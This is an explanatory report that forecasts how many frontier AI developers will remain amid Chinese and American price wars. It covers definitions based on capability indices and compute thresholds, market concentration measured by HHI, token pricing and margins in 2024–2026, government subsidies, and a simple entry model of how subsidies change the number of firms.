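# Forecasting how many frontier AI developers will remain under state-driven price wars

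## What counts as a frontier AI developer, and how many are there now?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models with capabilities at or near the best available. OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States are the best-known examples, and they compete with Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Most developers sell access to their models by subscription or by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. Several also release some models as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Prices have fallen steeply as rivals undercut one another, and government money, cheap inputs and protection may keep weak competitors in business longer than their sales would.

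A forecast of how many frontier AI developers will remain in a few years depends heavily on who counts as one today. In December 2026, a strict definition includes three developers, all American, while a generous one includes about twelve, seven of them Chinese. The prediction that fewer than five will remain is already true under the strict definition, but under the generous one it would require most of the developers to drop out.

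### Compute, revenue and capability as yardsticks

Legislators have mostly identified frontier developers by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into producing a model. California's SB 53, a transparency law from 2025, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which had combined revenue with their affiliates of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on factors such as how many businesses use them.

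The tenfold gap between the two laws' compute thresholds matters in practice. A common approximation of training compute is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, released its M4 model in December, and IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) gives its size as 66 billion active parameters out of 2.74 trillion in total. By that approximation, a model of this size reaches the European threshold after about 25 trillion tokens and the Californian threshold after about 250 trillion. Developers commonly train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so M4 probably crosses the European threshold. Unless MiniMax used enormous extra compute in later training stages, M4 probably misses the Californian one, even though no Chinese model scores higher on the main independent index.

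Fixed compute thresholds have a more serious problem for forecasting, because a developer that has crossed one continues to qualify, and more developers qualify as chips get cheaper, no matter how far ahead the leaders have moved. Counting the developers that remain requires a definition that a company can stop meeting.

Revenue is more useful for measuring market concentration than for deciding which developers count as frontier. It directly affects who can pay for the next model, but Google, Meta and Alibaba fund their models from much larger businesses, and their accounts do not cleanly separate what the models earn. A rule based on revenue would also exclude a young company with a first-rate model and few customers.

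The remaining measure is distance from the best model on a capability index. Two indices are widely used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, infers one general score from a model's results on many benchmarks, giving more weight to harder ones. Epoch AI explains that the scores mean nothing by themselves, because it set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The other is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equally. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the fifth version in October, with 60 percent of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private.

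The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on whether the benchmarks are public or private. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5, the best open-weight model's deficit grew from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI acknowledges that open-weight developers may tune their models harder to known benchmarks, which would make its estimate of the gap too small. Most Chinese developers publish open weights, and they are the companies whose place at the frontier is in doubt. An index built on public tests would overrate them, so the Artificial Analysis index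 is the better basis for a count.

### A strict rule and a loose rule

Under the strict rule, a developer counts if its best model scores at least 80 percent of the leading score on the current Artificial Analysis index. Under the loose rule, it counts if one of its models scored at least half of the leading score at any time in the past twelve months. Both rules require the developer to have trained the model itself. A subsidiary counts with its parent, so two developers that merge count as one.

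A fixed score would not work as a threshold, because every new version of the index shifts the scale. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50, up from two in early June. In October, on version 5, only Anthropic and OpenAI scored above 50. Using a percentage of the leading score only partly solves the problem, since harder tests also widen the gaps between models. Moonshot's best model had 95 percent of the leading score in July, 79 percent in October on the new version, and 72 percent in December. The first drop reflects both new tests and new models. The second shows that Moonshot fell further behind, because the tests stayed the same while the leaders improved.

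The twelve-month window in the loose rule keeps a company from dropping out of the count between two releases. It also delays the removal of companies that have left, so a count that looks stable may still include some of them.

The fullest December ranking is in Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that relays the Artificial Analysis scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the article classes as a step below Google's flagship, has 54. These three companies hold the top ten places. The strict bar is 80 percent of the leading score, or 52, and tenth place is at 51, so no other company clears it.

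| Developer | Country | Score against the leading score | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 65 of 65 (December) | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | US | 62 of 65 (December) | yes | yes |
| Google | US | at least 54 of 65 (December) | yes | yes |
| Meta | US | 48 of 53 (September) | no | yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | US | 54 of 60 (July) | no | yes |
| MiniMax | China | 47 of 65 (December) | no | yes |
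| Moonshot | China | 47 of 65 (December) | no | yes |
| Alibaba | China | 42 to 47 of 65 (December) | no | yes |
| Zhipu | China | 42 of 65 (December) | no | yes |
| StepFun | China | 32 to 42 of 65 (December) | no | very probably |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 of 58 (October) | no | yes |
| ByteDance | China | no score in these rankings | no | probably |
| Mistral | France | 26 of 58 (November) | no | no |
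| Microsoft | US | no score in these rankings | no | no |

Scores from before late October belong to older versions of the index. The ranges for Alibaba and StepFun follow from their places in the ranking.

Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, are the American companies that are hard to classify. Both were close to the top in the summer. Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 in September on what was then called version 4.3. Neither company has a model in the December top ten. But in October a newer Meta model, Muse Wonder, had the best result on one component of the index, a test of reasoning over professional documents. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of tax work, Muse Wonder passed 6 percent of attempts and Grok 4.7 passed 5 percent, compared with 4.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These differences are too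 small, and the test too narrow, to rank the developers, but the results suggest that neither company has dropped out.

SpaceX also rents spare chips to its rivals. According to *The Warring States Period*, an investor's post from July 2026, Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month and Google's parent Alphabet pays $920 million a month. This income gives SpaceX some reason to stop competing with them, but so far it has kept training Grok.

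Among the Chinese developers, MiniMax's standing has changed quickly. Its M4 scored 47 in December, while its previous model, M3, scores 19 on the same index, less than a third of the leading score. DeepSeek's place is less secure than MiniMax's. Its V4.1 Flash has a score of 32, which was 55 percent of the leading score in October but is 49 percent of Anthropic's current 65. DeepSeek will fall off the loose list in late 2027 unless it releases a stronger model.

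ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, qualifies because of its computing resources. Huxiu cites an estimate from the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each control computing capacity equivalent to 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, five times the capacity of ByteDance's model team and more than 36 times DeepSeek's. ByteDance would therefore have about seven times the compute of DeepSeek, which clears the bar, so ByteDance very likely can too. This inference is based only on compute, and a published score should override it.

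Mistral, the only European candidate, does not qualify. A November snapshot by Raschka (2026) records a score of 26.0 for its Mistral Large 4, 45 percent of the leading score at the time. Mistral Large 4 also scored zero on the tax benchmark, but so did Moonshot's Kimi K3, so that result is weak evidence. Microsoft trains its own models and sells a great deal of access to other developers' models. Artificial Analysis did not include Microsoft among the six labs it listed in July or among its October leaders, and distributing someone else's model does not satisfy either rule.

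The strict count is therefore three and the loose count about twelve. Ten of the twelve have scores that meet the loose threshold. Tencent, Ant Group and Xiaomi also have recent models, all outside the December top twenty. If all three turned out to score above half the leading score, the loose count would be fifteen. Lowering the strict threshold from 80 percent to 70 would add at least MiniMax and Moonshot to the strict count.

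Other counts fall within this range. *The Warring States Period* counts ten "at-scale" labs: the same five American ones, four Chinese ones and Mistral. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which is close to the strict list.

The strict count is also very unstable. The same 80 percent rule would have admitted at least six developers on the July scores, and Google was not among the six that Artificial Analysis named. By December, Google had risen above the bar and Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot and Zhipu had fallen below it, though none of those four had closed or stopped releasing models. Forecasting the strict count therefore largely means forecasting how far the leaders pull away, and only partly which developers survive.

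### Concentration: how many developers matter?

A list gives a developer with 1 percent of the market the same weight as one with 50 percent. Competition authorities account for differences in market share with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Four firms with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent score 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives the large firm most of the weight.

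The effective number of firms is 10,000 divided by the HHI. It is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. The lopsided four-firm market has an effective number of 1.9. American agencies regard a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which is equivalent to having fewer than about five and a half equal-sized firms.

The most careful recent measurement is by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's study of the whole AI supply chain. It reports three figures for the model layer, and they differ by more than a factor of ten:

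| What the shares measure | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Usage on OpenRouter, by provider, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 firms |
| Models released, by developer, 2025 | about 490 | about 20 firms |
| Models released, by country, part of 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

The count of releases is the least informative measure of firms. It gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship, and the 2025 sample defines "frontier" broadly enough to include 164 models. The country figure is based on only 23 models released up to July 2026, and Akimitsu labels it provisional. The complete data for 2025 are a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares give an HHI of about 4,040, equivalent to about two and a half equally sized countries. The data for both years show many firms concentrated in two countries.

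OpenRouter is a poor sample of the AI market, so its usage shares are weak evidence that the market is competitive, even though the largest provider has only 19 percent and no other reaches 16. OpenRouter lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection, so it attracts customers who like to switch and who watch prices. It misses people who use ChatGPT or a Chinese chatbot directly, and companies that buy from a developer or a cloud provider under contract. It also measures activity rather than spending, so a customer who runs a cheap model all day counts for more than one who pays a high price for a few hard tasks. Akimitsu acknowledges that the data are a snapshot of a single platform. Chinese open-weight models account for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter and American developers for 33 percent, which shows how unrepresentative the sample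 is.

Comparing revenue gives nearly the opposite result. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (August 2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic above $100 billion, and that of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at slightly more than $2 billion. The Chinese figure comes partly from market rumour, but even if the true figure were three times as high, the ratio would still be more than fifteen to one.

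Treating the five companies as the whole market, with $102 billion between them, gives a rough HHI. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had $50 billion, their shares would be 49 percent each and the HHI would be about 4,800. *The Warring States Period* puts Anthropic above $60 billion. If Anthropic had $60 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, the HHI would be about 5,000. The effective number of companies is about two in both cases.

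That calculation overstates concentration because it leaves out Google, Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba. Alibaba's AI products bring in about $7.3 billion a year, though some of this comes from hosting other companies' models. There is no clean figure for the other three. Adding a hypothetical third seller with $30 billion would lower the HHI to about 3,400, or three effective firms. The investor's post quotes $175 billion for all AI revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had $50 billion of that and countless tiny sellers shared the rest, the HHI would be about 1,630, or six effective firms. That is surely too low, since the total includes many companies that train no frontier model, yet it is still higher than the HHI from OpenRouter. A reasonable estimate for revenue is an HHI between 3,000 and 5,000, or two to three effective firms, which agrees fairly well with the strict count.

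### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters often begin with what happened in similar cases before they look at the details of the present one. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the share of them in which the outcome occurred is the base rate. If ten industries had gone through subsidised price wars, and seven of them had lost more than half their firms within a decade, the base rate for such a loss would be 70 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

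Choosing the reference class is harder than calculating the base rate. Frontier AI resembles solar panels in some respects, aircraft in others and early search engines in others, and each comparison suggests a different number of survivors. The definition of the outcome matters just as much. Histories of older industries usually record a firm as gone when it stops producing, which in AI corresponds roughly to leaving the loose list. A carmaker two years behind the best engineering of its day still counted as a carmaker, but an AI developer that far behind has left the strict list and may have left the loose one. Base rates from other industries therefore apply most directly to the loose count of about twelve, while the strict count of three depends more on the cost of keeping up with the leaders.

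## Is the price war in AI driven by governments?

Base rates from subsidised industries such as solar panels apply to AI only if governments are also paying for its low prices. So far, governments have paid a small part. Private companies started the price war in 2024 and financed most of it, and several of them raised prices in 2026 for commercial reasons. Most of the state money in DeepSeek, about 28 billion yuan ($4 billion), arrived in the autumn of 2026, after DeepSeek had made its deepest price cut and largely reversed it. That money can prolong the price war but came too late to have caused it.

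### Prices from 2024 to 2026

Developers charge separately for input tokens (the text a customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model writes), and output usually costs several times as much. In May 2024 DeepSeek set the input price of its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, and much larger companies responded within about a week. ByteDance charged 0.8 yuan for its best model, Alibaba cut some prices by up to 97 percent, and Baidu made two smaller models free, as Lim (2024) reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*. ByteDance said its price was 99 percent below the industry average, but later accounts often describe that figure as a cut from an earlier price.

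Prices kept falling through 2025 but rose early in 2026. Zhipu raised its subscription price by 30 percent in February, and from late March Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent announced several increases, up to fourfold for one Tencent model. The Wire China linked the increases to agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told the magazine that agents can raise the cost of serving one user by a factor of 10 to 100.

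A second round of cuts followed within weeks. In late May, DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent and Xiaomi cut prices by up to 99 percent. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) listed the responses in June: Tencent cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70 percent, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3, and Alibaba sold its newest model at half price during a shopping festival.

In July, Moonshot instead charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, more than any other Chinese model. Customers accepted the price. Moonshot's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to almost $1 billion in September, according to *价格战在中国大模型行业结束了，但成本战才刚开始*, a history of the price war on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体.

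DeepSeek's prices fell and rose again within four months. It launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 per million output tokens and cut the price to $0.87 in May. In August it began charging $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. This was a steep increase from the May price, but the peak price is only 14 percent above the launch price, and the off-peak price is 43 percent below it. The smaller V4-Flash became 200 to 400 percent more expensive at peak hours, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Its input price rose from 1 yuan, the same as V2's in 2024, to 3 yuan.

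Two averages show Chinese model prices rising. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put the average price at 6.8 yuan per million tokens in late 2025 and 13.46 yuan in 2026 (through August). It put typical foreign models released in 2026 at 117.8 yuan, according to 澎湃新闻's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026). Morgan Stanley found that the average output price across eight Chinese developers rose from 12.2 yuan in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to 龙's *中国模型正“走出”价格战，“走向”智能战*.

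The academy used each model's price at launch, as 钛媒体 points out, so an expensive new flagship raises the average, while a later cut such as DeepSeek's in May does not lower it. Developers added expensive models at the top of the range while cheap models stayed cheap, so neither average means that customers paid almost twice as much for the same service.

American developers were meanwhile adding cheap models at the low end of their ranges. Liu (2026) reported in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI announced cuts of 80 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and that Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. The broker Daiwa calculated in November that average list prices had fallen since August by about 31 percent at OpenAI and 47 percent at Anthropic. It attributed the fall in token prices mainly to new low-priced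 models and more efficient serving, according to 智通财经's *大和：中国AI Token价格战或重塑行业价值分配 短期看好IaaS相关企业* (2026). Daiwa found that Chinese models were still cheaper on average but no longer reliably better value.

By August the two countries' price ranges overlapped:

| Model | Developer | Price per million output tokens, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $25.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $15.00 |
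| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | $4.40 |
| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | $3.96 at peak, $1.98 off-peak |
| V4-Flash | DeepSeek | about $1.34 at peak, $0.67 off-peak |

In October five Chinese developers released new models within ten days, and only Moonshot lowered its list price, by about a third. List prices had become a poor guide to what customers pay, because models differ in how many tokens they use. Despite the cut, the new Moonshot model's cost per task on Artificial Analysis's index barely changed. DeepSeek kept its list price, but its updated model wrote shorter answers and the cost per task fell from $0.40 to $0.26. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness* reports that token prices also stayed mostly flat during China's big November sales, when most other goods were discounted.

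### Do developers sell below cost?

A low price can reflect a low cost, or it can mean that somebody else is covering a loss. Whether a developer is selling at a loss depends on which costs count. Serving cost includes the chips, power and maintenance needed to answer customers' requests. Full cost also includes research, training and salaries.

DeepSeek charges far more than its serving cost. In the first seven months of 2026, it had a gross margin of 82.9 percent on its API, the service through which software developers pay for access to its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors in May that the API business should earn back the cost of its equipment in ten months. Zhou (2026) calculates in *The Price of Intelligence* that if the equipment lasts five years, it brings in six times its cost at that rate. Equipment then takes up a sixth of revenue, which leaves a margin of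 about 83 percent, almost exactly the reported figure.

The 75 percent cut in May probably did not push DeepSeek's prices below its serving costs either. At a margin of 82.9 percent, serving costs are about 17 yuan for every 100 yuan of sales. Even if DeepSeek had earned that margin entirely at the old prices, the same tokens would have brought in 25 yuan after the cut, well above the 17 yuan cost. This calculation simplifies by treating the API as a single product with a constant cost per token. An unnamed industry insider claimed in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) that DeepSeek's price was close to the cost of electricity alone, but that is hard to reconcile with the reported margin.

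Some cuts clearly followed falling costs. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as its predecessor to store earlier parts of a conversation, and DeepSeek lowered the prices of output and repeated input when it released the model. With the May cut, however, DeepSeek chose to take a smaller margin on V4-Pro. It had launched that model only a month earlier, so the April price already reflected the design's efficiency.

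Other developers have less room. MiniMax had a gross margin of only 17.8 percent in the first half of 2026. Moonshot's margin is uncertain but probably much thinner than DeepSeek's. In a test by an Nvidia distributor, processing a million input and a million output tokens with K3 cost about $17.70 in rented computing. Moonshot charges about $12 for the same amount on K3.1 Pro, a newer model of the same size. A single test is weak evidence, though, and Moonshot surely pays less than the retail rental rate. Free chatbots are priced below serving cost by definition. Alibaba's discounted plan for programmers may be as well, since Alibaba releases it in small daily batches that sell out within minutes, which is unusual for a company that profits from each sale.

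The Chinese start-ups with known accounts are all losing money when all their costs are counted. DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan in those seven months, lost 715 million and spent about 11 billion on computing infrastructure. If it had doubled every price and lost no customers, it would have raised another 475 million, less than a twentieth of its infrastructure spending. Morgan Stanley does not expect Zhipu to break even before 2028.

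American developers look fairly similar on this measure. OpenAI's gross margin was 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic expected 63 percent for the year. 张 compares these figures with DeepSeek's 82.9 percent, but they cover whole companies, and DeepSeek's company-wide figure is 44.6 percent. It is presumably lower because DeepSeek's free chatbot uses computing power and brings in little revenue. Leading developers in both countries cover the cost of serving their paying customers and rely on investors or a parent company for much of their other spending, so whether governments are driving the price war depends on how much of that outside money they provide.

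### What governments pay for

Government support reaches developers through investment, purchases, cheap inputs and limits on their rivals. The main known amounts are:

| Support | Amount | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| State investors in DeepSeek, first round, June 2026 | about 1 billion yuan | 2 percent of the round |
| State investors in DeepSeek, second round, autumn 2026 | about 28 billion yuan | 27 percent of the round |
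| City-owned investors in Zhipu, March 2025 | about 1.8 billion yuan | Zhipu raised about $4 billion from new shares in July 2026 |
| Shanghai's compute vouchers, July 2025 | 600 million yuan | DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in seven months |
| Power discounts in three Chinese regions | up to 50 percent of the bill | probably no more than 5 percent of serving cost |
| US Defense Department contracts, July 2025 | up to $200 million each for four developers | under 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 |
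| US government stake in Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion | Intel makes chips and trains no frontier model |

DeepSeek is the most important case. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), published shortly before DeepSeek's first funding round closed, described China's national AI fund as leading the round. The fund has about 60 billion yuan, but it put only 980 million into a round of about 51 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed around 20 billion and Tencent 10 billion.

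State investors supplied 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised in the second round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). China Mobile and CITIC Securities, both state-controlled, put in about 8 billion yuan each. Over both rounds, state investors supplied about 19 percent of the money and technology companies about 42 percent.

An investment by a state-owned company is not necessarily a subsidy. European competition law treats public money as aid only if a private investor would have refused the same deal, and by that standard DeepSeek's second round looks commercial. China Mobile bought into the same holding vehicle as Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Investors in that vehicle have no votes, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The only exception to the no-vote arrangement is the national AI fund's small first-round investment, which did not go through such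 a vehicle.

杨 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that demand for shares exceeded supply, that DeepSeek rejected some investors, and that most of those who asked for better terms were told the terms were not negotiable. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from joining such a structure. A government using its money to control DeepSeek's prices would probably have insisted on better terms.

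Cheap electricity can account for only a small part of the price cuts. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rents for about $72 an hour and draws roughly 15 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $1.50 an hour, or 2 percent of the rental price. Power is a larger share of the owner's cost, and Chinese chips use more of it for the same work. But even if power made up 10 percent of serving cost, halving the power bill would save only 5 percent, far less than the price cuts of 75 to 99 percent.

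The vouchers and usage subsidies are harder to assess because the spending is scattered across many local governments and published totals are incomplete. Compute vouchers help companies pay for rented computing, and other programmes help them pay for access to models. These programmes mostly subsidise buyers, which makes customers less sensitive to price. That helps weak developers find customers but gives sellers no reason to charge less.

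American support is also small in cash terms, but chip policy may be worth a great deal. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which keeps Chinese developers short of computing power. The benefit to American developers does not appear in any budget, but it probably exceeds the value of their defence contracts. Chinese policy adds to the shortage. According to Lin, Beijing blocks companies from buying some American chips that they could legally import, to steer demand towards Huawei. Morgan Stanley names the higher running cost of domestic chips as one likely reason for DeepSeek's August price increase. Both governments' chip policies have therefore been pushing Chinese prices up.

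Chinese developers also have some protection at home. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, partly by choice, so Chinese developers face no direct competition in their largest market from the two strongest sellers.

### Rules on low prices and on Chinese models

By driving a price war in AI, the Chinese government would undermine its own campaign against involution, the kind of competition that exhausts every company in an industry. The campaign began in 2025, and Lin counts AI among the industries that officials told to compete on quality instead of price.

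The detailed rules issued since then are aimed at factories. In September 2026 China's economic planning agency and its market regulator explained how officials should decide whether a price is illegally low. Officials should compare it with the seller's own cost of making the product or, if they cannot establish that cost, with the industry average minus a margin. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) presents the rules as a measure for industrial goods, and Yu's *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (2026) describes them as a test for manufacturers. Ten days later the market regulator promised cost investigations and more supervision of pricing on internet platforms, according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). The platform rules might eventually cover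 AI services, but the regulator's examples came from e-commerce.

The September test would be awkward to apply to AI because the result would depend on which costs regulators counted. If they counted only the cost of serving models, DeepSeek would pass easily and MiniMax narrowly, while free products would fail. If they also counted research and training, most of the industry would fail, including the developers that Beijing most wants to succeed.

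Officials have also been friendlier to cheap tokens than to cheap solar panels. In June, during the second round of cuts, the state-owned Global Times presented falling token prices as a sign of technical progress and cheaper chips and power. In August, a senior engineer at the telecoms academy argued in 新华每日电讯's *词元该如何定价？* (2026) that low prices can reflect real skill, and that the actual problem is that buyers cannot judge the quality of what they pay for. The article calls for standard metering of tokens, as with water and electricity. The academy has published minimum service levels, including at least 55 output tokens a second and a 99.9 percent success rate. Standards like these could drive out the weakest providers without any rule on prices.

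The campaign has therefore barely affected AI, and it does not explain why prices rose, because DeepSeek's increase took effect more than three weeks before the September rules. Besides the cost of domestic chips, Morgan Stanley attributes the increase to strong demand for V4 and the need to pay for research.

In the United States, the pressure is on buyers. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to the news site The Record. They warned that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were coming to depend on these models and that removing them later would take years. They also called for stronger American open models.

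Such a ban would cost Chinese developers less revenue than one might expect from their number of American users, because a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers usually pays the developer nothing. Moonshot's licence for K3, however, requires companies that sell access to the model and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a commercial agreement. If other developers copy these terms, a ban would cost them more.

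Lin also warns that broad sanctions would help the Chinese government consolidate the industry. If Washington treats every Chinese developer as an arm of the state, independent ones have less reason to keep their distance from Beijing. Sanctions have not been fatal so far. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025, and 18 months later Zhipu raised about $4 billion from shareholders.

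### Strategy, market fight or rich backers?

In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Luong (2026) argues that the Chinese government deliberately supports open and inexpensive models because it wants AI to spread through the whole economy. On this account, wide use lets developers build on one another's work, which improves the models and widens their use further. Factories and robots that run the models also generate data that American developers cannot easily obtain. Low prices speed up both processes. China's AI+ plan of August 2025 made widespread adoption an official goal.

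Luong gives good evidence of what Beijing wants but weaker evidence of who sets prices. The paper shows that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025 as state support grew, but private companies had their own reasons to release them. Luong also leaves open whether China chose this approach or adapted to a shortage of chips, and partly attributes low prices to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software. If the state had a strategy of keeping AI cheap, officials should have resisted when Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek all raised prices in 2026, but there was no visible sign that they did.

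Lin instead calls the behaviour of Chinese developers "state-enabled but market-conditioned". More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, often against one another and against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's AI plan openly gives competition with other regions as its reason for investing. Companies then compete for customers and researchers, and the central government tries to restrain this competition while claiming the winners as its own. Lin's account fits the timing of the price cuts much better. Baidu followed Alibaba within hours in 2024, which looks like a response to a competitor, not a planned move.

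But Lin gives no total for provincial spending, so the "enabled" part of the phrase is hard to test. Lin also wrote in June that no price floor was in sight. DeepSeek called its May price cut permanent but raised prices less than three months later. Companies can end a market-driven price war when they decide they would rather have the revenue.

The third explanation, that rich parent companies and investors pay for the price war, best fits the evidence on funding. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent could all afford to sell tokens at a loss in 2024, and for those with cloud businesses, cheap models were also a way to attract customers. DeepSeek, which moved first, was the project of a hedge fund that had taken no outside capital. Stock markets have since become another source of funding. In July 2026 MiniMax raised about $2 billion from shares and convertible bonds, in addition to Zhipu's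 $4 billion.

American developers get little direct government money for serving models, yet their average list prices fell by 31 to 47 percent in about three months. Their backers are also far richer than those of Chinese developers. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate puts Chinese investment at $98 billion, which is also far less than the American total. Competition and private capital are evidently enough to produce steep price cuts. Chinese subsidies could still have had an indirect effect, since cheap Chinese models put pressure on American prices. But the known subsidies are too small to account for much of the Chinese discount.

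The price cuts up to mid-2026 would very probably have happened without any government involvement, though with somewhat fewer small developers taking part. "State-driven" is therefore a poor description of how the price war started. The term fits better if it means only that government money helps to prolong the price war, and it has become more accurate since the autumn of 2026. At DeepSeek's rate of spending in the first seven months of the year, the 28 billion yuan from state investors would pay for about 18 months of computing infrastructure.

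## How does a subsidy change the number of firms in an industry?

A subsidy can raise the number of firms in an industry by drawing in new ones or by keeping existing ones from leaving. In Chinese shipbuilding, an unusually well-measured example, nearly all of the increase came from new firms. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that subsidies between 2006 and 2013 brought in 79 extra shipyards and prevented five closures. The increase did not last, and almost half of China's active yards disappeared between 2009 and 2020.

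### When does a firm enter?

Economists usually model entry in two stages, as Polo (2016) explains in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*. Many potential entrants first decide whether to pay a fixed cost. Those that pay it then compete, and each earns less as their number grows. A firm therefore enters only if it expects to earn enough to cover its fixed cost, given how many others it expects to enter. Entry stops when one more firm would make a loss.

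AUEB's *Static Models of Oligopoly*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, works out the number of firms for a simple case. Identical firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and producing one more unit costs nothing. The price falls in a straight line as total output X rises:

p = 1 − X/S

Here S is the size of the market. A firm that produces x units earns x(1 − X/S). It expands until the price of one more unit only just makes up for the lower price on all its other units, which happens when 1 − X/S = x/S. If there are n equal firms, X equals nx, so each firm produces S/(n + 1). The price is then 1/(n + 1), and each firm earns S/(n + 1)². Firms keep entering until this profit has fallen to the fixed cost F, which gives the number of firms:

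n = √(S/F) − 1

If S/F is 36, five firms survive. Each earns S/36, exactly its fixed cost, and a sixth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to S/49, which is less than F. If the government pays three quarters of F, firms cover only the remaining quarter. The ratio of S to the fixed cost each firm pays itself rises to 144, and the market supports eleven firms. If the government then withdraws the subsidy, the market again supports only five, and six firms must exit.

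Buyers gain less from the six extra firms than the fall in price suggests. The price halves, from 1/6 to 1/12, but total output rises by only a tenth. The industry's spending on fixed costs more than doubles, from 5F to 11F, and the government pays 8.25F of the new total.

Because of the square root, small subsidies do very little. A subsidy that covers a share s of the fixed cost multiplies n + 1 by 1/√(1 − s). Starting from five firms, the formula gives these numbers, rounded down:

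| Share of fixed cost that the government pays | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 20 percent | 5 |
| 50 percent | 7 |
| 75 percent | 11 |
| 90 percent | 17 |

If governments covered 19 percent of every AI developer's fixed costs as a gift, the same percentage as state investors' share of DeepSeek's funding, the number of developers would rise from twelve to thirteen under the formula.

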